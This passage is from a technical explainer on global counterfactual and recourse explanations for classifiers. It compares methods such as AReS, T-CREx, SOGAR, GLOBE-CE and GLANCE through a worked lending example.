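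The search is often easier than NP-hardness suggests. For all five types, it needs no more calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, than there are features. For global necessary reasons, the solver checks for each value whether some input in the class lacks it. A lender with records can find a sufficient reason even more easily, because any approved applicant's complete description is a global sufficient reason against rejection. The values in which that applicant differs from a rejected one form a credulous reason. The hard part is finding a short or low-cost reason.

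There can also be many candidates. For the tree models, Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list all the counterfactuals that change as few features as possible. They found a median of 19 per prediction and a maximum of 17,697, excluding 428 predictions for which the search did not finish within five minutes.

The type of model also matters. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies global sufficient reasons that stop being sufficient if any value is dropped. Finding one takes polynomial time for a single decision tree, but is co-NP-hard for sets or lists of if-then rules and for combinations of trees. Rules that look simple to a reader may therefore be harder to explain exactly than a tree. Even for a single tree, finding the shortest such reason is probably intractable.

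Ordyniak and colleagues use "global contrastive explanation" to mean a global sufficient reason against a class, whereas *Why this and not that?* (2025) uses it to mean a description of essentially all the differences between two classifiers.

### What changes when exceptions are allowed

The axioms omit several things that matter to the lender's applicants. When values are recorded only as high or low, A and B look identical, although B needs twice as large a raise. Changing savings to high also looks like the same small change for everyone, although it requires a change of 1 unit for E and 6 for B.

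Whether a reason exists can depend on how the features are recorded. With savings in whole units, A has 1 and B has 0, so the rejected applicants no longer share a savings value and "savings low" is no longer a global necessary reason. Grouping the values restores it only if the groups fit the model. If "high" savings started at 5, E would have high savings and be rejected, while someone with the same income and debt but savings of 6 would have the same grouped features and get a loan. Suitable thresholds can be read off the trees in a model built from decision trees, but a neural network has no such list of thresholds.

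A global reason must also hold for inputs that may never occur. Suppose the lender also rejects people with high income, low debt and high savings because they would repay too early to be profitable. Rejection then has no core value, and "savings high" no longer guarantees a loan. But "savings +6" still works for all six applicants, so a summary that allows exceptions or covers only actual applicants would not have to change.

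Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that tolerating exceptions can also make the computation easier. They study sets of features without particular values. They call a set "sufficient" if holding its features fixed preserves the decision, which is the opposite of Amgoud and Cooper's usage. An exact global reason of this kind must include every feature that ever affects a decision. For the lender, that means income, debt and savings, so the explanation is almost uninformative.

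The relaxed version requires only that the decision stay the same with a chosen average probability. Suppose the lender's eight possible applicants are equally common. If a person's savings are fixed and the other features are drawn at random, the decision stays the same with an average probability of 81 per cent. Savings alone are therefore enough if the required probability is 80 per cent.

Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature can never lower this average, although it can lower the probability for one person. With no features fixed, a random applicant is rejected, as C was, with a probability of 3/8. Fixing income at C's high value lowers this to 1/4, because a high income makes approval more likely. Fixing each applicant's income raises the average over all applicants from 53 to 56 per cent.

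This difference determines whether a simple search works. The search starts with all the features in the fixed set and removes them one at a time while the average stays high enough. Because fixing more features can't lower the average, the search ends with a set from which no more features can be removed. On a fixed sample of data, the search takes polynomial time for any model that is itself fast to run. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

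The result doesn't carry over directly to summaries made of actions, which must also specify new values and keep the changes small. Kavouras and colleagues prove that choosing the best few actions is NP-hard, and their proof already assumes a finite sample and allows failures.

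## How are shared rules and trees of actions learned?

An algorithm that learns a recourse summary has to divide the affected inputs into subgroups and choose an action for each. It has to make these choices together, because whether "savings +2" is a good action depends on who is in the subgroup, and whether D and E belong together depends on which actions are allowed. Real data allow too many combinations to try one by one, so every method restricts the candidates, and most don't guarantee finding the best summary among those that remain.

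### Two-level rules and their score

In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) write each rule of AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries) as a triple (q, c, c′), where q describes the subgroup, c the current feature values and c′ the new ones. The conditions c and c′ must mention the same features and differ in the value of at least one. A rule applies to an input that satisfies both q and c.

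Suppose the lender sorts each feature into bins two units wide, so that 3–4 and 5–6 are neighbouring income bins. AReS could then return this summary:

| Subgroup (q) | If (c) | Then (c′) | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt 2–3 | income 3–4 | income 5–6 | A, B |
| debt 6–7 | savings 4–5 | savings 6–7 | D, E |
| savings 2–3 | income 3–4, debt 4–5 | income 5–6, debt 2–3 | F |

The candidate conditions come from apriori, an algorithm that finds combinations of values that occur in at least a given share of the data. Rawal and Lakkaraju set this share to 1 per cent. Both the subgroups and the rules come from these candidate conditions, unless an auditor chooses the subgroups.

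AReS then looks for the set of triples R that solves

maximise λ₁(U₁ − wrong(R)) + λ₂ cover(R) + λ₃(U₃ − featurecost(R)) + λ₄(U₄ − featurechange(R))

The weights λ₁ to λ₄ are the user's choice, and the constants U₁, U₃ and U₄ only keep each term from becoming negative. The other quantities are:

- wrong(R) is the number of affected inputs for which a triple applies but fails, added up over all triples.
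- cover(R) is the number of affected inputs to which at least one triple applies. Rawal and Lakkaraju call this coverage, but it includes people whose action fails. Divided by the number of affected inputs, it gives the assignment rate, the share to which a summary assigns an action whether or not it works.
- featurecost(R) adds up, over all triples, the cost of each feature that the triple changes.
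- featurechange(R) adds up, over all triples, how many bins each feature moves. A change of category counts as one.

Three limits keep the summary readable. In the experiments, it could have at most 20 triples, 7 conditions in q and c together, and 10 different subgroups.

The two cost terms are summed over rules, regardless of how many people each rule covers. If every feature has a cost of 1, the third row of the table adds 2 to featurecost and 2 to featurechange, and it adds 1 to cover because of F. It is worth including only if λ₂ is greater than 2λ₃ + 2λ₄. If a thousand applicants were like F, the row would add a thousand to cover, but it would still add only 2 to each cost term. A summary with a good cost score can therefore still include difficult changes for most applicants.

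Rawal and Lakkaraju start each weight at 100 and lower the weights one at a time, checking the result on 5 per cent of the data. They stop when the summary assigns actions to fewer than 95 per cent of the inputs, when more than 2 per cent match several triples, or when actions fail for more than 15 per cent of the affected inputs.

The feature costs need a source too. Rawal and Lakkaraju doubt that even experts can put a number on how hard a feature is to change, but expect them to be able to say which of two features is harder. They convert such answers into costs with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an expert calls feature i harder than feature j is

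pᵢⱼ = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

where βᵢ and βⱼ are the two costs. If three experts in four say that income is harder to change than savings, the cost of income is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The comparisons determine only such differences. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the probabilities the same, yet it would make changing two features look much worse compared with changing one. The overall level therefore depends on the prior assumptions used in the estimation. No experts took part in the experiments, where Rawal and Lakkaraju drew the probabilities at random.

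### What AReS guarantees

Finding the best set of triples is NP-hard, so AReS uses a local search. It starts with the highest-scoring triple, then adds, removes or swaps triples to improve the set.

A theorem about this kind of search gives a lower bound on the score. It applies to submodular objectives, in which adding a triple to a large set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the large one. With k limits, the search reaches at least

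1 / (k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

of the best possible score, where δ is a small positive number. For the three limits of AReS, that is just under 19 per cent.

This guarantee is nearly useless, because an empty summary already satisfies it under ordinary weights. U₁ is the number of affected inputs times the maximum number of triples, so six applicants and 20 triples give 120. A summary with no triples makes no mistakes and gets all 120 points, while assigning an action to everyone would add only 6. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the empty summary gets at least 95 per cent of the best possible score.

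The proof also has a gap. The theorem requires each limit to be a matroid, so it must always be possible to add some triple from a larger permitted set to a smaller one and still have a permitted set. Rawal and Lakkaraju state that all three limits have this property, but the limit on subgroups does not. For example, if only one subgroup is allowed, a set with one triple for men can't add either triple from a set with two triples for women.

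Another theorem in the paper bounds the share of affected people who get an action that fails. If every affected person has some action that works, this share is at most 1 − ρ, where ρ is the guaranteed fraction of the best score. With ρ at 19 per cent, up to 81 per cent of people could get an action that fails. This bound holds only for a summary with a single triple, because the proof sets the maximum number of triples to one. With 20 triples, the same derivation gives a bound of about 16, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. AReS may still produce good summaries, but only testing them can show this.

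### Local counterfactuals as a special case

Rawal and Lakkaraju also prove that the AReS objective includes those of several local methods as special cases. To get a local counterfactual for A, one lets q and c together contain A's complete description, admits every possible input as a candidate for the new values, removes the limit on conditions, and sets λ₂ and λ₃ to zero. One also requires exactly one triple, since an empty summary would otherwise have the best score. The remaining terms penalise a failed action and a large change, as does the formula of Wachter and colleagues when the classifier returns only 0 or 1.

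The theorem assumes that each feature has finitely many values, and it concerns only what the methods optimise. It doesn't make AReS a practical way to compute local counterfactuals, because with 20 features of ten values each, the list of candidates would contain 10²⁰ inputs.

### Fewer and better candidates

Even in its normal use, AReS has too many candidates. If apriori returns n conditions, a simple implementation checks n³ combinations to find the valid triples, which is a billion for n = 1,000. Raising the frequency threshold shortens the list but loses useful triples. Continuous features make this worse, because a few wide bins lead to unrealistic actions and many narrow ones make apriori slow. Ley and colleagues point out a further difficulty in their 2022 paper. If a classifier approves few people, the most frequent combinations of values mostly describe rejected people, and the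 search needs a huge number of triples before it finds actions that work.

In Fast AReS, Ley and colleagues kept the form of the summary but changed how the candidates are generated and selected.

They offer two other ways to generate triples. The first drops every condition whose combination of features occurs only once in the list, because no other condition could serve as its "if" or "then" counterpart. This produces the same triples with less work. The second finds new values separately for each "if" condition. It runs apriori again on the inputs that don't satisfy the condition, using only the features concerned, to look for values that other people commonly have. The resulting triples differ from the originals, and the gain is largest for continuous features.

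Fast AReS then evaluates only a fixed number of the triples and can discard those that don't help anyone new. On the German Credit dataset, one list of 119,708 triples gave 84 per cent of affected inputs an action that worked, but a small part of the list was enough to achieve this. When Ley and colleagues instead raised the frequency threshold to get an equally short list, the figure was 27 per cent. Finally, the method can sort the remaining triples by how many people they help and pass only the best to the local search.

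Ley and colleagues also simplified the search by leaving out the exchanges and repetitions that the theorem relies on, because these made little difference in their tests. They call the formal guarantees "largely a misdirection of efforts", which seems fair given how weak the guarantees are. They also tried a simpler objective, the share of people helped minus λ times the average cost. In the reported experiments, however, they set the weights on cost to zero, so the search maximised only the share of people helped.

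### One action in each leaf

AReS rules can miss some applicants and overlap for others. No triple in the table above applies to C. When several triples apply to someone, AReS chooses the one with the highest success rate among all the inputs it applies to, which may not work for that person. If one triple works for 90 per cent of its inputs and another for 80 per cent, someone whom only the second would help is given the first. Such overlaps were rare in Rawal and Lakkaraju's experiments, at 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of inputs, but they had set up the tuning procedure to keep overlaps below 2 per cent.

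Kanamori and colleagues' Counterfactual Explanation Tree avoids both problems because each input ends up in exactly one leaf. However, the leaf's action may still fail, so a tree may give C an action that doesn't lead to a loan, where AReS would give C no action.

To learn the tree, the algorithm has to find the best action for each group and a good way of dividing the inputs into groups. The best action is the one with the lowest weighted score, which is again the average cost plus γ times the share of failures. To divide the inputs, the algorithm uses a stochastic local search, which makes random changes to a tree to look for a better total score, with a penalty for every additional leaf. The search is not guaranteed to find the best tree, and two runs can produce different ones. The documentation page *CET* describes a reimplementation that by default runs for 1,000 iterations, builds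 trees up to three questions deep and divides features into five bins to find possible questions.

The same γ can have very different effects in different leaves. Suppose the lender's tree separates D and E from A, B, C and F, and γ is 3. For D and E, "savings +2" works for both and scores 2, while "savings +1" fails for D and scores 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, so the leaf gets the action that works for both. For the other four, "income +2, debt −2" works for everyone and scores 4, but "income +1", which works only for A, scores 1 + 3 × 3/4 = 3.25. B, C and F would be told to earn more and would still be refused. Because the four face different obstacles, an action that works for all of them requires larger changes, which here add more to the score than the three failures do. Their leaf gets the action that works for everyone only if γ is above 4.

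### Regions and the inputs they suit

T-CREx, the method that *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* introduces, doesn't use fixed actions. Its rules describe regions to move into, such as "savings at least 6", and each person goes as far as necessary. A region R is a valid rule if it passes two tests:

share of the data in R ≥ ρ

share of the data in R to which the classifier gives the wanted class ≥ τ

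The first share is called feasibility because it is assumed that people can more easily reach a region that already contains many others. The second is the rule's accuracy, with τ typically set to 0.9 or 0.99.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate, a decision tree or a set of trees that imitates the classifier. Each node of a tree corresponds to a box-shaped region, defined by a range for each feature, and all these boxes are candidate rules.
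2. Keep the valid boxes that don't lie inside a larger valid box.
3. Extend all the edges of these boxes to divide the whole input space into a grid of cells.
4. Take one point in each cell and find the rule with the lowest cost for it.
5. Merge cells that share a lowest-cost rule by training another decision tree on these points. Its leaves are the metarules, which state for which inputs each rule is best.

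The cost in the fourth step is

cost(x, R) = number of features of x that must change to enter R − feasibility(R)

Because feasibility is at most 1, the number of changes matters most and feasibility mostly breaks ties. One point per cell is enough because all inputs in a cell lie on the same side of every edge, so they must change the same features to reach any given rule.

For the lender, suppose the surrogate reproduces the approval rule exactly and splits on savings first. It yields two rules, "savings at least 6" and "income at least 5, debt at most 3, savings at most 5". Their edges create eight cells, one for each combination of high and low values from the previous section. Three of these cells contain rejected applicants. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the lender's data fall under the savings rule and 30 per cent under the income-and-debt rule.

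| Applicants | Cost of the savings rule | Cost of the income-and-debt rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | income and debt |
| C, D | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | income and debt |
| E, F | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 | savings |

The metarules for rejected applicants therefore assign the savings rule to those with both low income and high debt, and the income-and-debt rule to everyone else.

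An auditor can read the whole tree as a global summary. To get a local explanation for A, one follows the tree to the metarule that applies to A and compares A's values with it, without any new computation. The resulting advice is to raise income to at least 5 while keeping debt at 3 or less and savings at 5 or less. The tree also shows when the advice would change. In an example with the Adult income dataset, an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week would be classed as a high earner if they were married and had a bachelor's degree. At 55, the same person would also have to work at least 41 hours.

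A's explanation includes an unnecessary condition on savings, since savings above 5 don't count against an applicant. The surrogate split on savings first, so all its later boxes inherit a limit on savings. If it had split on income and debt first, the income-and-debt rule for the same classifier would not mention savings, but the savings route would be broken into two smaller boxes. T-CREx measures each rule's accuracy against the classifier's own outputs, so a poor surrogate doesn't make bad rules look good, but good regions that match none of its boxes are lost. Using more trees provides more boxes to choose from but tends to split the inputs among more rules, and the paper recommends starting with a single tree.

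The summary also depends on the data. If the two shares were reversed, with 30 per cent of the data under the savings rule, that rule would have the lowest cost for all six applicants. Their changes would total 23 units, compared with 14 under the metarules above and 10 with local counterfactuals. The method's cost doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts how many features change but not by how much. Even with the better metarules, D has to reduce debt by 4 units when 2 more units of savings would be enough.

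The paper leaves out distance because distances vary continuously, so no region of any real size would be guaranteed a single best rule. That claim is too strong, since no rejected applicant with savings of 5 can do better than save one more unit, whatever their income and debt. But the boundary between inputs nearer to one rule and inputs nearer to another is usually slanted, and a grid of boxes can't follow it exactly. T-CREx also has no way to mark a feature as unchangeable, so a rule may require someone to become younger.

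A rule's accuracy describes the data already in its region, so an accuracy of 90 per cent does not mean that a person who follows the rule has a 90 per cent chance of success. Someone who makes the smallest sufficient change arrives at the region's edge, where the refused 10 per cent may well be concentrated. For some values of ρ and τ, no region is valid, and one has to start again with less demanding values. The size of the grid can also be a problem. With four rules and ten features, it could have 9¹⁰ cells, about 3.5 billion, though it has far fewer when rules share edges.

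### Searching all shallow trees

SOGAR (Summaries of Optimal and Global Actionable Recourse), by Chatzis and colleagues, again uses trees with one fixed action in each leaf. It replaces the random search with an exact one and the weighted sum with a Pareto front.

Learning starts with a list of every allowed action. An action combines up to three edits, each of which flips a yes/no feature, changes a category, or moves a numeric feature up or down by one or more bins. Users can exclude features or allow them to change in only one direction.

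The cost of an action is its maximum percentile shift,

cost(a, x) = maxⱼ | Qⱼ(a(x)ⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ) |

where Qⱼ(v) is the share of people whose value for feature j is at most v. Suppose F's raise moves F past 15 per cent of applicants and the debt reduction moves F past 10 per cent. The cost of doing both is 0.15, the same as for the raise alone. Any further change is free as long as it is smaller than the largest one, so only the limit of three edits stops an action from changing everything a little.

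Before searching, SOGAR applies every action to every affected input and stores the cost and whether the action fails in a table. The search uses the same pairs of action and input repeatedly, and with the table it never has to run the classifier. In one experiment on the Adult dataset, with more than 100,000 actions and 19,199 affected inputs, the table has over 1.9 billion entries.

The search itself uses dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. For a set of inputs S and a maximum depth d, let T(S, d) be the pairs of total cost and number of failures that the best trees can achieve. Then

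T(S, 0) = best { ( Σ cost(a, x), Σ fail(a, x) ) : a is an allowed action }

T(S, d) = best { u + v : u ∈ T(S_yes, d − 1), v ∈ T(S_no, d − 1), for any question }

The sums run over the inputs in S. A question divides S into S_yes and S_no, and "best" keeps only the Pareto front of these pairs. Discarding the rest is safe because costs and failures add up across leaves, so replacing a subtree with a better one for the same inputs improves any tree that contains it.

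The lender's applicants show how this works, with cost again measured in units. Take the question "are savings at least 4?" For D and E, the best pairs are (2, 1), from "savings +1", and (4, 0), from "savings +2". For the other four they are (4, 3), (8, 2), (12, 1) and (16, 0). Adding each pair from one side to each from the other gives eight totals, of which five remain: (6, 4), (8, 3), (12, 2), (16, 1) and (20, 0). The algorithm does the same for every other question. One of them, "is debt at most 4?", leads to (15, 1), which replaces (16, 1). The complete front for trees with at most one question is:

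| Total cost | Failures | Question | Action if yes | Action if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | savings at least 4? | savings +1 | income +1 |
| 8 | 3 | savings at least 4? | savings +2 | income +1 |
| 12 | 2 | savings at least 4? | savings +2 | income +2 |
| 15 | 1 | debt at most 4? | income +2, debt −1 | savings +2 |
| 20 | 0 | savings at least 4? | savings +2 | income +2, debt −2 |

Other trees may achieve the same totals. The cost includes actions that fail, as it does for Kanamori and colleagues.

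As with the lender's single actions, a weighted sum would miss part of this front. It could never select the third row, because that row beats the second only if each failure counts for more than 4 units of cost, and beats the fourth only if each failure counts for less than 3.

An exact search also avoids a trap for methods that choose one question at a time. If every applicant must get an action that works, the best single question is "are savings at least 4?", with a total of 20. Keeping that question and adding the best follow-up on each side lowers the total to 13. But the best tree with two levels of questions starts with "is debt at most 4?", which costs 21 on its own:

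- Debt at most 4
  - Debt at most 3: income +2 (A, B)
  - Debt 4: income +1, debt −1 (F)
- Debt at least 5
  - Debt 5: debt −2 (C)
  - Debt at least 6: savings +2 (D, E)

Its total is 12, the lowest possible with four actions.

This tree is optimal only for these six people. A new applicant with an income of 3, a debt of 5 and no savings would be told to reduce debt by 2 and would be refused again, because the tree's action for a debt of 5 is based on C, whose income is high. Chatzis and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring at least 50 affected inputs in each leaf, or 500 for Adult. On the Employee Attrition dataset, their trees had nearly the same costs and failure rates for new inputs as for those used to build them.

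A tree is also optimal only for a particular classifier, cost function, list of actions and maximum depth, which is 3 by default. The bins determine both the possible questions and the possible sizes of a change. If the lender's savings bins were five units wide, "savings +2" would not be on the list of actions, and SOGAR would return the best tree without it. Finer bins, deeper trees and longer actions make the guarantee of optimality more meaningful but the search slower. Users can set a time limit and take the best trees found so far, but those trees are not guaranteed to be optimal. Users still have to choose among the results, and on Adult one complete front contained 4,142 trees.

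## How are shared directions and small sets of actions found?

Rules and trees assign an action to each subgroup. A summary can be shorter if it leaves out the subgroups and lists the same few actions or directions for every affected input. The search must then find the few changes that help the most people with the least effort.

### Moving one group onto another

The term "global counterfactual explanation" comes from work that had no classifier to explain. In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues, 2020), the inputs are cells, described by the activity of many genes. A learned function r compresses each cell's data into a few coordinates, where cells of the same type tend to form a cluster. To find out what distinguishes two clusters, Plumb and colleagues look for one change δ that moves the first onto the second. They minimise

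‖r(x̄₀ + δ) − r̄₁‖² + λ‖δ‖₁

where x̄₀ is the average cell of the first cluster and r̄₁ is the average compressed position of the second. The term with λ keeps most genes unchanged. Simply subtracting one cluster's average from the other's would change many hundreds of genes, and in one example even the 250 largest of these changes did not reliably move cells into the right cluster.

For more than two clusters, the method learns a change δᵢ from one reference cluster to each other cluster i. It gets the remaining changes by subtraction, so the change from cluster 1 to cluster 2 is δ₂ − δ₁. This keeps the explanations consistent, because the changes from one cluster to another and back add up to zero.

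The same approach works badly for a lender, because it aims for the average of the other group and ignores the decision boundary. If approved applicants had on average 12 more units of savings than rejected ones and were otherwise alike, matching the averages would require "savings +12", although "savings +6" works for all six applicants. Consistency doesn't suit classifiers either. E needs only 1 more unit of savings to be approved, but someone with E's income and debt and savings of 12 would have to lose 7 units to be rejected. The method also requires r to be differentiable, which rules out decision trees, and Ley and colleagues point out that it cannot handle categories.

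In *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Becker, Burkart and colleagues map a classifier's decisions instead of looking for shared changes. Their method cuts the feature space in half along every feature and tests random points in each box. If the classifier gives all the points in a box the same class, the method labels the box with that class. Otherwise, it divides the box again. To explain an input, the method searches neighbouring boxes for the nearest one with a different label. The global explanation consists of two-dimensional slices through this map and a few representative inputs with their counterfactuals.

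Once the map exists, looking up a counterfactual is very fast. But with 14 features, each cut splits a box into 2¹⁴ (16,384) smaller ones, and Becker and colleagues found that the method became impractical at about 12 to 15 features. Its counterfactuals were also mostly further from the inputs than those of Wachter and colleagues. Above all, each input still gets its own counterfactual, so readers have to work out which changes many inputs share.

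### How GLOBE-CE finds a direction

GLOBE-CE searches directly for shared changes. It draws random directions, scales them all to the same cost, applies each to every affected input and keeps the one with the highest coverage. It then tries a range of multipliers k along that direction to find the smallest that works for each input. To find several directions, it adds whichever one works for the most inputs not yet covered at the fixed cost. Ley and colleagues' experiments used directions with a cost of 2 and multipliers up to 5, so no change could cost more than 10, the cost of crossing the full range of one feature divided into ten bins.

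Random drawing is the default, but gradients can be used to find promising directions for a neural network. For an ensemble of trees, the draw can favour the model's most important features.

The fixed cost can determine which direction GLOBE-CE chooses. Suppose the lender compares two directions: savings alone, and equal amounts of extra income and reduced debt. At a cost of 4, "savings +4" works for D, E and F, while "income +2, debt −2" works for A, B, C and F, so GLOBE-CE chooses the income-and-debt direction. When the distance can vary from person to person, that direction covers everyone at an average cost of 4.33, but the savings direction does so at 3.83. At a fixed cost of 6, GLOBE-CE would choose savings, because "income +3, debt −3" still fails for D. Trying several fixed costs and comparing the directions again after scaling is therefore worthwhile.

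A chosen direction shows how coverage and cost rise together. For the savings direction, each applicant stops as soon as the lender would approve the loan:

| Largest increase allowed | Works for | Coverage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 1/6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | D, E | 2/6 | 1.50 |
| 4 | D, E, F | 3/6 | 2.33 |
| 5 | A, C, D, E, F | 5/6 | 3.40 |
| 6 | all six | 6/6 | 3.83 |

Ley and colleagues call this a coverage-cost profile. Users can pick a row after seeing the results, without deciding in advance how to weigh an extra unit of cost against a failure.

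### When one direction is enough

A single direction is guaranteed to be as good as separate local counterfactuals only if the decision boundary is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. Such a classifier approves an input x if the score w·x + b is at least 0, and a change δ raises this score by w·δ. For a given Euclidean length, the score rises most when δ points the same way as w. This direction is the same for every input, so the closest counterfactuals for all rejected inputs lie in the same direction and differ only in distance.

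A different lender might score applicants as income + 2 × savings − 20. The shared direction is then 1 unit of income for every 2 of savings. An applicant with a score of −5 needs "income +1, savings +2", and one with a score of −10 needs twice as much. If some features are harder to change, the direction shifts towards the easier ones but remains the same for everyone. The argument assumes that every feature can change freely, so it does not hold if, for example, one applicant's income is fixed.

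The original lender has two routes to a loan, and no single direction suits everyone. This matters for audits because Ley and colleagues suggest applying the same direction to two subgroups to make their costs easier to compare. Along the savings direction, the applicants with low savings (A, B, C and F) need 5 units on average and those with higher savings (D and E) need 1.5. Along the income-and-debt direction, the averages are 3 and 7, so the higher-savings group appears disadvantaged instead. With local counterfactuals, the averages are 1.75 and 1.5. A gap along one direction may therefore reflect the choice of direction more than how the model treats the groups.

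### Directions for categories

An increase in savings can be doubled, but it isn't obvious what it means to double a change in job type. Classifiers usually receive a category as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current category. Adding a direction to this list gives numbers that don't describe any category, so GLOBE-CE picks the category with the largest number.

In an example from Ley and colleagues, a feature has four categories and the direction is δ = (0, −1, 1, ½). Multiplying it by k and adding it to each possible input gives:

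| Current category | After adding kδ | Changes to category 3 if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −k, k, k/2) | k > 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1 − k, k, k/2) | k > 1/2 |
| 3 | (0, −k, 1 + k, k/2) | already there |
| 4 | (0, −k, k, 1 + k/2) | k > 2 |

The third number in δ is the largest, so people can only move to category 3. No one moves until k exceeds ½, when the direction is equivalent to the rule "if 2, then 3". When k exceeds 1, the rule becomes "if 1 or 2, then 3", and when k exceeds 2, everyone moves to category 3.

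The same is true of any direction. If δ_max is its largest entry, people in category i change category when

k > 1 / (δ_max − δᵢ)

so increasing k only ever adds categories to the "if" part of the rule. The multiplier k doesn't measure effort here. In the experiments, a change of category costs 1 whatever the value of k, and someone who is already in the right category pays nothing.

A direction can't move people in different categories to different destinations. For example, it can't represent the rule "if unemployed, then part-time; if part-time, then full-time". Ley and colleagues accept this limitation and note that rules such as "if A, then B or C" are also impossible, although choosing either B or C would not increase the cost.

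With several categorical features, the rules take effect one after another as k rises. A cumulative rules chart lists them in this order. The next table summarises the chart for one direction on German Credit, where F1, F2 and so on stand for a feature's categories:

| Rule added | Coverage so far | Gain in coverage | Average cost for the inputs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| account status changes from F2 to F4 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 1.00 |
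| account status changes from F3 to F4 | 36.0% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| account status changes from F1 to F4 | 81.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| telephone changes from F2 to F1 | 83.7% | 2.5% | 1.80 |
| employment changes from anything else to F4 | 93.9% | 10.2% | 1.95 |

Each row adds a rule to those above it. Changing account status alone is enough for 81.2 per cent of the affected inputs. The telephone rule helps another 2.5 per cent at an average cost of 1.80, so about four in five of them have to change both features. With all the rules, the average cost for the inputs helped is 1.12, and 6.1 per cent of the affected inputs still don't get the desired class.

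Unlike a plain list of rules, the chart shows that account status dominates this model's decisions and how many people depend on each further change. However, readers need the dataset's key to know what F4 means, and a rule that changes the classifier's decision may be useless as advice. For example, registering or giving up a telephone probably wouldn't make anyone a better borrower.

### Why a short list of actions is hard to choose

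GLANCE looks for fixed actions. Kavouras and colleagues prove that choosing the best few is NP-hard even when cost is ignored, because the task then amounts to the maximum coverage problem.

When only coverage matters, repeatedly adding the action that helps the most new people always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

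The guarantee holds because the number of new people an action helps never increases as the list grows. On its own, "income +2" helps two of the lender's applicants, A and B. If the list already contains "savings +5", which works for everyone except B, then adding "income +2" helps only one more applicant, B.

Average cost, by contrast, can rise or fall when an action is added. Adding "income +2" to "savings +5" lowers the average from 5 to 4, because A switches to the lower-cost action and B enters the average at a cost of 2. Adding the same action to "savings +1", as in the earlier example, raises the average.

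### How GLANCE builds its list

GLANCE doesn't try to solve the problem exactly. It groups people who could use similar actions, in four steps:

1. Divide the affected inputs into k small clusters with similar features.
2. Find m different actions that work for the centre of each cluster, using DiCE or another local method.
3. Merge the two most similar clusters and pool their actions. Repeat until only s clusters remain.
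4. From each remaining cluster's pool, choose the action that works for the most members.

In the third step, the distance between two clusters is d₁ + d₂, where d₁ is the distance between their centres and d₂ is the distance between their average actions. Two people with different incomes can therefore end up in the same cluster if both need to reduce their debts. Including d₂ is meant to prevent a problem raised earlier by Kanamori and colleagues, who objected that clusters based on features alone lead to poor shared actions because people with similar features may lie on different sides of a bend in the decision boundary.

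Suppose each of the lender's applicants starts as a separate cluster with two candidate actions, one for each route to a loan. For A, these are "income +1" and "savings +5". If both distances are sums of absolute differences, GLANCE merges A, B and F, then adds C, and finally merges D and E. The resulting two clusters are the groups in the best two-action summary.

For D and E, the most effective candidate is "savings +2", which works for both. For A, B, C and F, it is B's "savings +6", the only candidate that works for all four. The two actions cover everyone at an average cost of 4.67, compared with 3.33 for the best pair. A better action for the larger group, "income +2, debt −2", is never considered because it isn't on any individual's list of candidates.

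GLANCE can find such compromises only if the local method also proposes changes larger than necessary. The version of DiCE in the main experiments often does, because it changes features at random until the decision changes. More candidates improve the chances of finding a good action, but GLANCE has to test each one on the inputs. There is no guarantee of how close the resulting list comes to the best one.

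The last step also puts coverage ahead of cost. In an example from Kavouras and colleagues, GLANCE may choose an action that works for everyone at a cost of 2.3 over one that works for 98 per cent at a cost of 1. They left cost out deliberately because its meaning varies between applications. They also point out that people can choose any action on the final list, not just the one for their cluster. A lender who knows what the changes cost could easily use a different criterion in this step.

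An earlier version of the paper also describes T-GLANCE, which uses a tree to divide people into subgroups. Auditors choose which features it may use. At each step, the algorithm generates new actions for the two subgroups that a split would create, and chooses the split that most increases the share of people helped. The printed formula for this increase subtracts in the wrong order, so an improvement comes out negative, but the text makes the intended order clear. The formula also weights both subgroups equally, so a large improvement for ten people can outweigh a small loss for a thousand.

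### Do directions or actions make the better summary?

Ley and colleagues argue that a fixed direction with varying distances largely avoids the trade-off between coverage and cost. Kavouras and colleagues answer that it does so only by ignoring size, since one direction can stand for a great many separate "micro-actions". The lender's figures support both sides. All the summaries in this table cover all six applicants:

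| Summary | Directions or actions listed | Different changes people make | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings +6 | 1 action | 1 | 6.00 |
| savings direction | 1 direction | 5 | 3.83 |
| best two fixed actions | 2 actions | 2 | 3.33 |
| savings direction and income-and-debt direction | 2 directions | 4 | 2.50 |
| best four fixed actions | 4 actions | 4 | 2.00 |
| best five fixed actions | 5 actions | 5 | 1.83 |

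Directions cost less than fixed actions when the same number of each is listed, whether one or two. Fixed actions cost less when the comparison is by the number of different changes. The savings direction leads to five different changes at an average cost of 3.83, while five freely chosen actions have an average cost of 1.83.

Both outcomes hold for any lender. A fixed action is a direction that everyone follows for the same distance, so letting people stop earlier can't raise the cost. The changes people make along a set of directions also form a list of fixed actions, so the best list of that length can't cost more. The two sides count different things, and no benchmark can show which count reflects how hard a summary is to understand.

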